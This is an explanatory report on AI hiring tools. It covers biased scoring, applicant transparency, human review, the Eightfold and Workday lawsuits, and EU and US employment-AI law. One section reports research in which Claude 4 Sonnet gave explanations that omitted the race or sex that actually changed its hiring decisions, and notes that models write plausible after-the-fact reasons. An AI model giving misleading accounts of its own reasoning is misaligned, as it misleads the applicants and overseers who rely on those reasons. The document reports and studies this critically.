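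Examiners can find more when they have more access to a tool. With a working copy, they can change an applicant's name and compare the scores. Wang and colleagues also had access to the internal numbers of some models. They found that post-training had shifted the representation of disability towards lower odds of hiring, and the representations of gender and race towards higher odds. A vendor's own documents are weaker evidence. Zhao and Wei accept them as evidence of how a company designs its product, but not as independent proof that the product works. They add that regulators' audits can reveal failures in practice but may leave out the vendor's name and details of the model. An applicant who reads such an audit may be unable to tell whether it covered the tool that scored her.

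### Reasons written by a language model

An employer can ask a language model for the reasons behind its rating of an applicant, but the model generates those reasons in the same way as any other text. If it gives the rating first, it then writes an explanation to fit, and it can produce a plausible defence of a low rating as easily as of a high one. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the rating, but so can details in the résumé that the reasons don't mention.

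In Karvonen and Marks' experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race or sex in its explanations, even when changing the candidate's race or sex had changed its decision. Any one of these changes may be random, but the model favoured Black candidates consistently across many résumés, so race must have influenced some decisions for which it gave other reasons.

A model can also detect a trait that it leaves out of its explanation. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested models on invented applications for teaching jobs. When asked for the applicant's race and gender, the models gave answers that closely matched those the researchers had intended to convey, though less powerful models, such as Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, sometimes gave no usable answer. The tested models are old, but newer ones are unlikely to be worse at identifying these traits.

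Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. The older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested hired fewer candidates when asked for reasons. If an employer screens all applicants without asking for reasons and then generates them only for those it rejected, it is explaining decisions the model might not have made if asked for reasons from the start.

An employer can test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing the résumé and running the model again. Suppose the model rejects the hospital's applicant because she has no bookkeeping certificate. The hospital runs several versions of her résumé 200 times each (the figures are invented):

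| Version of the résumé | Share of runs in which the model shortlists her |
|---|---|
| Original | 12% |
| With a bookkeeping certificate | 14% |
| With a man's name | 25% |

The certificate makes almost no difference, so the stated reason is wrong or at least unimportant. The name matters much more, although the explanation didn't mention it. If the certificate had raised the share to 70%, the stated reason would have been real, but it might not have been the only one. An applicant can't run this test herself because she doesn't have the hospital's prompt or know which model it uses.

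### A score that an applicant can check

A fixed scoring guide avoids much of this problem. Suppose the hospital gives one point for each year of payroll experience, up to four, and two points for a bookkeeping certificate, and interviews everyone with at least five points. An applicant with four years and a certificate expects:

4 + 2 = 6

The hospital's record shows the applicant's score as 1 + 2 = 3, so she can see that the error is in her years of experience. Perhaps the software read only her latest job. Someone at the hospital can check her résumé, correct the figure and invite her to an interview. If a language model had simply rated her 4 out of 10 for "limited experience", neither she nor the hospital could recalculate the rating.

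If a language model extracts the facts, the hospital has to disclose those facts as well as the points, because the model may have extracted them incorrectly. A score that applicants can recompute can still be unfair, for example if the hospital deducts a point for every career break, but applicants who can see the rule can object to it.

### How applicants react

In the best available test, a randomised experiment with recorded interviews by Avery and colleagues, telling applicants that an AI would assess them seems to have deterred few people. Completion rates differed by 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But if the researchers divided their 2,535 applicants about equally, the data are also consistent with a moderate effect of up to about 7 points.

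Telling people that an AI may be biased is different from telling them that an employer uses one. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) cites experimental evidence that knowing about algorithmic gender bias can deter qualified women from applying. An employer that publishes a poor audit result could therefore lose some of the applicants the audit was meant to protect. That is a reason to fix the tool before using it rather than hide the result, which would leave women to apply without knowing the risk.

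There is less evidence on whether disclosure changes how applicants present themselves. In the Philippine trial, which was also randomised, applicants asked the voice agent fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. This may be because they knew it was an AI, or because the agent led the conversation differently. In a study by Heo and colleagues, cited by Lau and colleagues, the gender of a chatbot's voice affected applicants' language, confidence and ratings of the interviewer. Neither study compared people who knew they were talking to an AI with people who didn't, so neither isolates the effect of disclosure.

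Lau and colleagues tested how an AI interviewer's appearance affects perceived fairness. They recruited 215 people online for a simulated job interview with a realistic video avatar that ran on a language model. The avatar was a Black or White man or woman, and matched the participant in both race and gender, in just one of these, or in neither. Everyone then received the same scripted rejection.

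Participants perceived more ethnic bias when the avatar's race differed from their own. Those who shared only one trait with the avatar rated the process as less fair than those who shared both or neither, which is hard to explain if people just prefer interviewers like themselves. Trust after the interview was high in every group. Participants were not applying for a real job, and they might have reacted more strongly to an actual rejection.

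Everyone received the same rejection, so the differences in perceived bias can't be due to different decisions. A polite avatar could likewise leave applicants satisfied with a tool that discriminates.

Other studies of perceived fairness report associations. Hosain and colleagues found that applicants who thought better of AI hiring systems rated the systems' procedures as fairer, partly because they found the systems useful, trustworthy and easy to use. But people who had already been treated well may have found the systems more trustworthy, so the finding does not show that a better explanation would make a process seem fairer.

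### Kistler v. Eightfold: are hidden scores consumer reports?

In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a proposed class action in a California court against Eightfold, which sells recruitment software (*Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*). Kistler says she has a computer science degree and about 19 years of experience in product and project management, and that she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025 but got no interview. By her account, the web addresses of the applications contained "eightfold.ai/careers", but nobody gave her a separate notice that Eightfold would assess her.

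The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law that also covers background checks by employers. They make a similar claim under a California law. According to the National Law Review, they have to prove only that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that the scores were biased.

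Using an Eightfold engineer's blog post, the complaint describes how the company calculates its Match Score, which runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5:

1. A language model compares the meaning of the résumé and the job description, so that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company can count as similar to a data scientist at an insurer.
2. The software calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the fit in seniority, the candidate's likely future job titles and the likelihood that the candidate would join such a company. It also compares the candidate with hiring managers and high-performing employees.
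3. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairs of candidates and jobs combines these features into a prediction and ranks the candidates.

Eightfold says it ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", but the outcomes it mentions in the marketing that Kistler and Bhaumik quote are interviews, offers and hires. A high score may therefore mean that employers have tended to choose similar people, which is weak evidence that the candidate would do the job well.

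If the FCRA applies, applicants would gain several rights:

| Stage | Duty | What the applicant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the employer gets the report | Give a separate, clear notice and get permission | Agree or refuse |
| Before a rejection based on the report | Provide a copy | Find errors while the job is still open |
| On request | Disclose the file and its sources | Learn where the information came from |
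| After a dispute | Investigate, correct errors and tell the employer | Ask the employer to look again |

These duties would give Kistler notice and access to her data, but not necessarily an explanation. She could add a missing skill, but it is harder to see how she could correct a prediction of her next job title, because there is no fact to compare it with. Damages for wilful violations are $100 to $1,000 each, so one such violation for each of 10,000 applicants would cost Eightfold $1 million to $10 million.

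Eightfold denies that the law covers it. The company moved the case to federal court in San Francisco, as MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026) reports, and argued that Congress wrote the Act to regulate "a materially different industry". In a later brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it said that it is a software company that neither compiles dossiers on applicants from third-party sources nor sells reports. It has also said that its platform uses data that candidates intentionally shared or its customers provided.

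The parties disagree about where the data come from. Kistler and Bhaumik cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say names LinkedIn, Stack Overflow and GitHub as sources for candidate profiles. But they allege only "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected Kistler's social media profiles, location and browsing data. Kistler has not seen her file, and the case is partly about her access to it. Both accounts could be partly true if Eightfold uses outside data to train its models but adds little of it to individual applicants' profiles.

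Guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, would have helped the applicants on this point. In 2024 the bureau said the Act could cover a company that collects people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. It rescinded the guidance in 2025, according to Built In.

The legal definition of a consumer report is also in dispute. A report has to contain information about matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics. A list of software skills might not qualify, but according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the applicants also allege that Eightfold labels people as "team player" or "introvert". Such labels fit the definition more easily. Another article in the National Law Review mentions an exemption for information that comes only from a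 company's own dealings with the consumer, which could help Eightfold if it scored only what applicants submitted.

An earlier case favours Eightfold. LinkedIn once offered employers a search for people who had worked at the same company as an applicant and might act as references. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge in California held that the results were not consumer reports and dismissed the case, according to Mintz (2015). The comparison is imperfect because LinkedIn's search identified possible references, while Eightfold rates the applicant.

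The court had not decided whether the Act covers Eightfold's scores when Mills reviewed the case on 1 October 2026. The TechTarget opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not judges, should decide this. Kistler and Bhaumik say in their complaint that the law has no exemption for AI, and that its supporters in Congress were already worried in 1970 about computers making people unemployable. That history supports a broad reading of the Act, but the court still has to decide whether Eightfold fits the definition.

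### Arguments against telling applicants more

Employers worry that applicants will game any criteria they disclose. Without a safeguard, the résumé-tailoring tool that Takano tested did often add qualifications the applicant lacked. But the tool needed only the job description, which employers publish anyway. If the hospital discloses that a bookkeeping certificate earns two points, it can ask to see the certificate. Every applicant could add the verb "executed" after learning that the model scores it higher, but that is a good reason for the hospital to stop scoring verbs.

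Vendors also want to protect trade secrets. But an applicant doesn't need the vendor's code to correct her work history, and Eightfold has already described its general method in a patent and a blog post. A regulator can examine the model itself under a duty of confidentiality. The applicant then has to trust the regulator's conclusion, but she could not have tested the model for bias herself.

The objection that nobody reads notices is harder to answer. The web address Kistler used included Eightfold's name, but she could not have learned about a score from that. The FCRA requires a separate notice so that employers can't bury it in other terms. But applicants have little choice about giving permission if refusing harms their applications, and Kistler says she could not opt out without that risk.

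The hospital's rejection email could list the facts that the software extracted, the points for each and a person to contact, because applicants have a reason to read this information when they are rejected. If 27 of 270 rejected applicants reply and each reply takes 20 minutes to check, the checks take nine hours. In the same time, a recruiter could have spent two minutes reading each of the 270 résumés.

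## Who answers for a decision: human reviewers, employers and vendors

Employers usually answer concerns about AI in hiring by saying that a person makes the final decision, which protects applicants only if that person notices and rejects bad recommendations. In experiments, biased recommendations often influenced the people reviewing them, and British employers' own accounts suggest that some managers barely look at low-scoring applicants. When the review fails, the recruiter, the employer and the vendor can each blame another, and American courts have only begun to decide which of them an applicant can hold responsible.

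### People who screen with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 American adults online to shortlist invented candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similarly good work histories. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to choose more people from one racial group than the other.

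The first round had no AI. In the other three, participants saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on tests of three real embedding models. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the results for the eight high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
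|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The 90% figure does not mean that White candidates got 90% of the places, because even a participant who followed the AI completely had one place left to fill. If participants chose two White candidates in 90% of rounds and one in the rest, each White candidate had a 95% chance of selection and each of the others had a 55% chance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.58.

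Since the four qualified candidates were about equally good, participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose between them. They might have resisted more if the AI had rejected a clearly better candidate. Most were not professional recruiters, and no real job depended on their choices. But hiring often involves choosing between similar applicants, and four minutes is not unusually short for reviewing five résumés. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of all rounds, even though the mismatch was obvious, and the researchers excluded those rounds.

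Taking an implicit association test before screening candidates seemed to help. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how strongly people associate racial groups with high or low status. Half the participants took it before screening and half took it afterwards. Those who took it first selected candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted beyond one session.

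Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when a severe bias matched familiar stereotypes. When the bias went against those stereotypes, their choices changed by 49% on average. They may have recognised only the bias that matched the stereotypes.

### Tests with professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do a task that stood in for work, such as adding up numbers for five minutes. The professionals then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done on the task.

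One group decided without AI ratings. A second saw ratings from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. A third saw ratings from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided without AI slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. European Commission researchers ran the study, and the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

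These professionals were much more independent of the AI than Wilson and colleagues' participants. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but it had learned from the same applicants, so it may have looked more accurate than it would be with new ones. Their applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, which gave them more reasons to disagree with the AI. But their own preferences influenced their choices as much with the AI as without it, so a reviewer who often overrides an AI may be correcting its bias or adding their own.

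A Danish study from 2026 is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, matching software that is not generative suggested 100 candidates. The recruiter could check this list before searching the CV database, or ignore it. The table compares how often women and men in the database reached each list:

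| List of candidates | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list, with no human review | 0.70 |
| People contacted when the recruiter ignored the AI's list | 0.81 |
| People contacted when the recruiter checked the AI's list and also searched | 0.85 |

The best evidence for human review comes from the vacancies where recruiters checked the AI's list. The ratio was 0.71 at the top of the list and 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from it. Both figures cover the same jobs, so differences between jobs can't explain the improvement. It is unclear how recruiters achieved it, because the search results hid names, photos and gender.

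The evidence that recruiters do better with the AI than without it is weaker. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the type of job. The AI's own ratio was 0.71 where they checked the list and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they did not. Much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from differences between the jobs. Kaya and Bogers also had no data on who got hired.

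More accurate tools may make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people stop paying attention when they expect the tool to be right.

### What reviewers do at work

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Nearly all felt they controlled hiring decisions. Yet many used AI to write the job requirements, the interview questions and the scoring guide, and then to summarise the answers. One recruiter forwarded AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely checked the transcripts. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants. She moved them to the interview stage "almost blindly",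 but still felt in control because the agent followed her instructions.

The sample is small, and the researchers contacted 560 people to find most of it, so the study can't show how common these habits are. It does show how a person can make the final choice while depending on AI for nearly all the information behind it. Some recruiters also responded to polished, AI-written applications by relying more on gut feeling and "culture fit", which could bring back biases they hoped the software would remove.

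*Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's 2026 follow-up report on employers, draws on evidence that more than 30 employers volunteered between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose who went forward. The regulator concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement.

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of that report, the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. In one case study, a tool rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated, even though a person clicked the button.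 A successful applicant can therefore get a human decision while an unsuccessful one in the same round does not.

Helping to design the scoring system does not count as reviewing an application, because it happens before anyone applies. The ICO does not count automatic filtering on a fixed requirement, such as the right to work in Britain, as a decision, because the software applies a rule without evaluating the person.

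The ICO based these findings on conversations and documents, not an audit, and did not measure what happened to applicants. Employers that volunteered may also have been more confident in their practices than those that did not. The ICO cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

### What effective review needs

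Human review can correct an AI only under certain working conditions:

- The reviewer has time to read every application, including those with low scores.
- The reviewer has the authority to change a result, and managers don't penalise them for slowing down hiring.
- The reviewer sees the original résumé or interview and does not depend on the AI's summary.
- The employer records each override, with the reason and what happened to the applicant afterwards.

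Of these, time costs employers the most. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Spending two minutes on each application would take 333 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work for one recruiter. If an employer claims that a person reviews every applicant, it should subtract these hours from the time it counts as saved by automatic scoring. British law lets it automate the decisions instead if it provides other safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

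A human reviewer's authority depends on what the employer rewards. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and said they rarely found out whether a decision had been right.

Reviewers need access to the original documents, but access alone is not enough, since Wilson and colleagues' participants had the résumés in front of them and still followed the AI. A reviewer could write down a provisional judgment before seeing the score, which should reduce the score's influence, although these experiments did not test this.

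An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose the hospital's AI recommends rejecting 270 of the 300 applicants for its payroll job, and recruiters reverse five of those recommendations. The AI may be accurate, or the recruiters may not be checking its recommendations. To find out, the hospital could give 50 of the rejected applications to another recruiter without the AI's scores. If that recruiter would interview one of the 50, the low override rate is probably justified, but if they would interview ten, the first recruiters are probably just following the AI. The hospital should also compare overrides for men and women to check whether its recruiters are adding their own bias.

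None of this makes full automation a safer choice. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works and found none establishing that an AI can safely make final employment decisions by itself.

### How vendor, employer and recruiter share a decision

An unfair rejection can result from several people's choices. Suppose a vendor's tool undercounts part-time payroll experience, a hospital sets a pass mark of 70, and a recruiter rejects everyone below it without opening their résumés. An applicant with six years of part-time experience scores 66 and is rejected. The vendor could have prevented this by building a better tool, the hospital by setting a lower pass mark, or the recruiter by reading her résumé.

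| Party | What it controls | What it is best placed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, its training data and the default settings | Errors that recur across many customers |
| Employer | The criteria, the pass mark and the time allowed for review | Selection rates among its own applicants |
| Recruiter | The decision on one application | Whether the score fits the résumé |

The recruiter has the least power to fix the problem, because rescuing one applicant doesn't change the tool or the pass mark. It therefore makes little sense for an employer to hold the recruiter mainly responsible. The vendor can correct the undercounting for every customer, but it may not know that the hospital uses 70 as an automatic cut-off. In its earlier audits, the ICO noted that many vendors did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but its later evidence suggests that employers use them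 that way anyway.

Reviewers and vendors may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how EU law divides responsibility for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Using hiring as an example, they ask whether an employer's reviewer has to accept the vendor's definition of fairness. A vendor might test for equal selection rates, while the reviewer thinks a fair tool should give equally qualified people the same score. The reviewer could then override a tool that is working as its vendor intended. Laux and Ruschemeier add that without an agreed correct answer, it is hard to prove that automation bias affected a decision.

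The contract between an employer and a vendor can decide which of them finally pays. An indemnity is one company's promise to cover certain losses of the other, and a liability cap limits the amount. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 to settle a discrimination claim, and its contract makes the vendor cover such losses up to one year's fees, or $30,000. The hospital bears the other $170,000. With no cap, the vendor could owe the whole sum. The applicant never signed this contract, so it generally can't take away her right to sue, but it affects how much each company could lose from a biased tool. James and Capper (2026), in *Algorithms in the hiring room*, advise British employers to review their terms with suppliers and recruitment agencies. An employer should also ask for the right to obtain scores and test results, because an indemnity payment won't help it find out what went wrong.

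### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on a vendor's responsibility began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large companies use to manage job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, in some cases allegedly within hours (Black Information Network, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

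In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the main claims to proceed. American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. Lin reasoned that Workday could be an agent if its customers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim proceed. When deciding whether a claim can proceed, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling established that a vendor can be liable but did not decide whether Workday is.

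On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. This allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants, and more than 15,000 have chosen to join. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, which two federal appeals courts have accepted. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive (2026). In early July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

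The ruling of 22 June 2026 on California law may matter more to vendors. Lin allowed the state claims to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Lin held that under California law an agent is directly liable for its own part in the conduct. If that reasoning stands, applicants would not first have to win a case against each employer, and people outside California could also rely on the state's law.

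Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools can use medical leave and similar gaps in employment as proxies for illness. But she dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own applicants, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either one.

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a wider class of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate, and this hearing will not settle that question because it concerns whether applicants can sue as a group.

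### Workday's defence and the missing data

Workday denies the allegations and says that its customers make the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its latest filings. Workday argues that the court would have to examine job by job whether it acted as an agent, because each customer chooses whether to switch on the AI features and how to configure them, and the customer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim.

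That last argument is a serious obstacle to a group claim, since an applicant whom the software never scored can't have lost a job because of the score. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, so fewer than one in five had enabled one.

Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with and without the features. This is weaker evidence, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually had many rejections. Their statements can't show how the two groups' rejection rates for older applicants compare.

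Workday has also said that its tools are not trained to use or identify protected traits, but they could still have a disparate impact through proxies. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. Such training could reproduce past bias, as may have happened with Amazon's model.

The disputed tools match and rank applicants. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. None of them writes text or holds a conversation, so the lawsuit is not a test of generative AI. The rulings on agency would still be relevant to a vendor whose language model scores résumés, because they concern the task the employer delegates, not the kind of software that performs it.

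To test for age discrimination, an expert would need applicants' ages, their scores and the employers' decisions. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age, and that their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. In June 2026 the court also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, Law360 reports. Privilege may encourage companies to test their tools candidly, but it also lets a vendor withhold the results from applicants and the court. An employer that keeps its own record of scores, decisions and voluntarily reported ages could run this test itself.

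## What the law requires of employers and vendors

The lawsuit against Workday began only after years of rejections, and the plaintiffs still lack much of the data they need to prove age discrimination. Legislators in Europe and several American states have passed laws that require employers and vendors to act earlier, by telling people about a tool, checking its results or keeping records. Many of these duties don't apply until 2027.

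| Law | Applies from | Decisions about workers it covers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | May 2018 | Significant decisions without real human involvement | Regulators and the people affected |
| California civil-rights rules | 1 October 2025 | Hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | State agency and the people affected |
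| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | 1 January 2026 | Recruitment through to dismissal | State agency and the people affected |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Hiring, pay and dismissal | State attorney general |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal without real human involvement | State officials |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
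| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring | National authorities |

### Which uses of generative AI are covered

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or decide on promotion or dismissal. It exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. A hospital therefore has high-risk duties if it uses a language model to score résumés, but not if it uses one to draft a job advertisement. The Act calls the vendor a provider and the employer a deployer. It applies to vendors that sell in the EU, wherever they are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, 2026).

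The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. The bill is much broader than New York City's audit law, which might not cover a score that has only the same weight as a recruiter's opinion. Colorado exempts most uses of technology in health care, but not a hospital's decisions about its own staff and job applicants.

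The Colorado law also excludes tools used only to summarise, translate or draft material for human review. This exclusion makes sense for a welcome email, but an interview summary can influence who gets the job. The employer could still argue that the law doesn't apply to the summary, as long as the tool produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result.

Colorado's law excludes general-purpose chatbots only if nobody intends or configures them for such decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. An HR officer who asks ChatGPT to rank résumés would probably bring the hospital under the law. However, a developer must provide documentation only for a tool that it or someone else marketed, configured or sold for this purpose. The hospital might therefore have to explain a ranking without help from the company that built the model.

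### Notice and explanation

From January, a Colorado employer must tell applicants before it uses a covered tool, although a prominent notice on its careers page is enough. If the decision goes against the applicant, the employer has 30 days to send her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it
- instructions for finding out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
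- an explanation of her rights to correct data and ask for human review

This could still leave the applicant without a useful reason. A letter that says "an automated tool scored your résumé, and we did not select you" describes the decision and the tool's role, but not what was wrong with the résumé. The 2024 Colorado law that this one replaced would have required the principal reasons for the decision. The attorney general must adopt rules on the content of these letters by 1 January 2027, which could require more detail.

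EU law goes further, though the EU has postponed parts of it. Under the AI Act, employers will have to tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and tell workers and their representatives before using one at work. A person seriously affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU did not postpone this right, which is in Article 86, but it did postpone the definition of a high-risk system on which the right depends, so applicants may struggle to use it before December 2027.

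The GDPR already gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain in an understandable way which personal data it used and how, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If applied to hiring, this ruling would favour a fixed scoring guide over a language model's general impression.

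Some transparency duties under the AI Act have also applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. One requires vendors to design chatbots and voice agents so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI interviewer in Europe must therefore identify itself as an AI, as Anna AI did in the Philippine trial.

Illinois employers that use AI in decisions from recruitment to dismissal must notify workers and applicants, and the state's definition of AI explicitly includes generative AI. An older Illinois law requires employers to explain how AI will assess a recorded video interview and to get the applicant's consent.

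California's SB 947 requires a separate notice for employees who are disciplined or dismissed by an employer that relied primarily on an automated system. According to the official text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the employer must disclose that reliance when it announces the decision, confirm that a person checked the output, and name someone the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. But the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer could avoid the notice by claiming that the manager's own view mattered more.

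### Human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. Having someone click "reject" is not enough for an employer to avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose scores decide which applicants a recruiter sees.

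Britain has loosened its version of this rule. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, employers can generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The American laws differ mainly in when the review takes place. Under SB 947, a California employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must first corroborate the output with evidence such as personnel files, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer can't corroborate. If the state brings a case and shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed these rules or did not rely primarily on the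 system.

Colorado requires human review only after the decision, and only if the applicant asks for it. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the result, and access to the main factors behind the output. They must look at the original evidence and not "default to the system output". These conditions match what the experiments on biased recommendations suggest reviewers need, but a regulator would find it hard to prove that a reviewer deferred to a score.

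The right to review has two large limits. The employer has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define, and the right to correct data doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct the number of years she worked in payroll but not the 4 out of 10 that a model gave her, which would change only if the reviewer changed it after seeing the corrected facts.

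The AI Act will require employers to assign oversight of a high-risk system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, weakened a separate duty to train staff in AI. It requires employers and vendors only to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, not to guarantee any particular level.

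### Testing for bias

The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures to prevent and correct them. To do this, they may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which the GDPR normally restricts. The amended Act's new Article 4a lets vendors of high-risk systems use such sensitive data for bias checks, and extends the permission to employers and to vendors of other AI systems. Several conditions apply:

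- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data and access to it, and uses safeguards such as replacing names with codes.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

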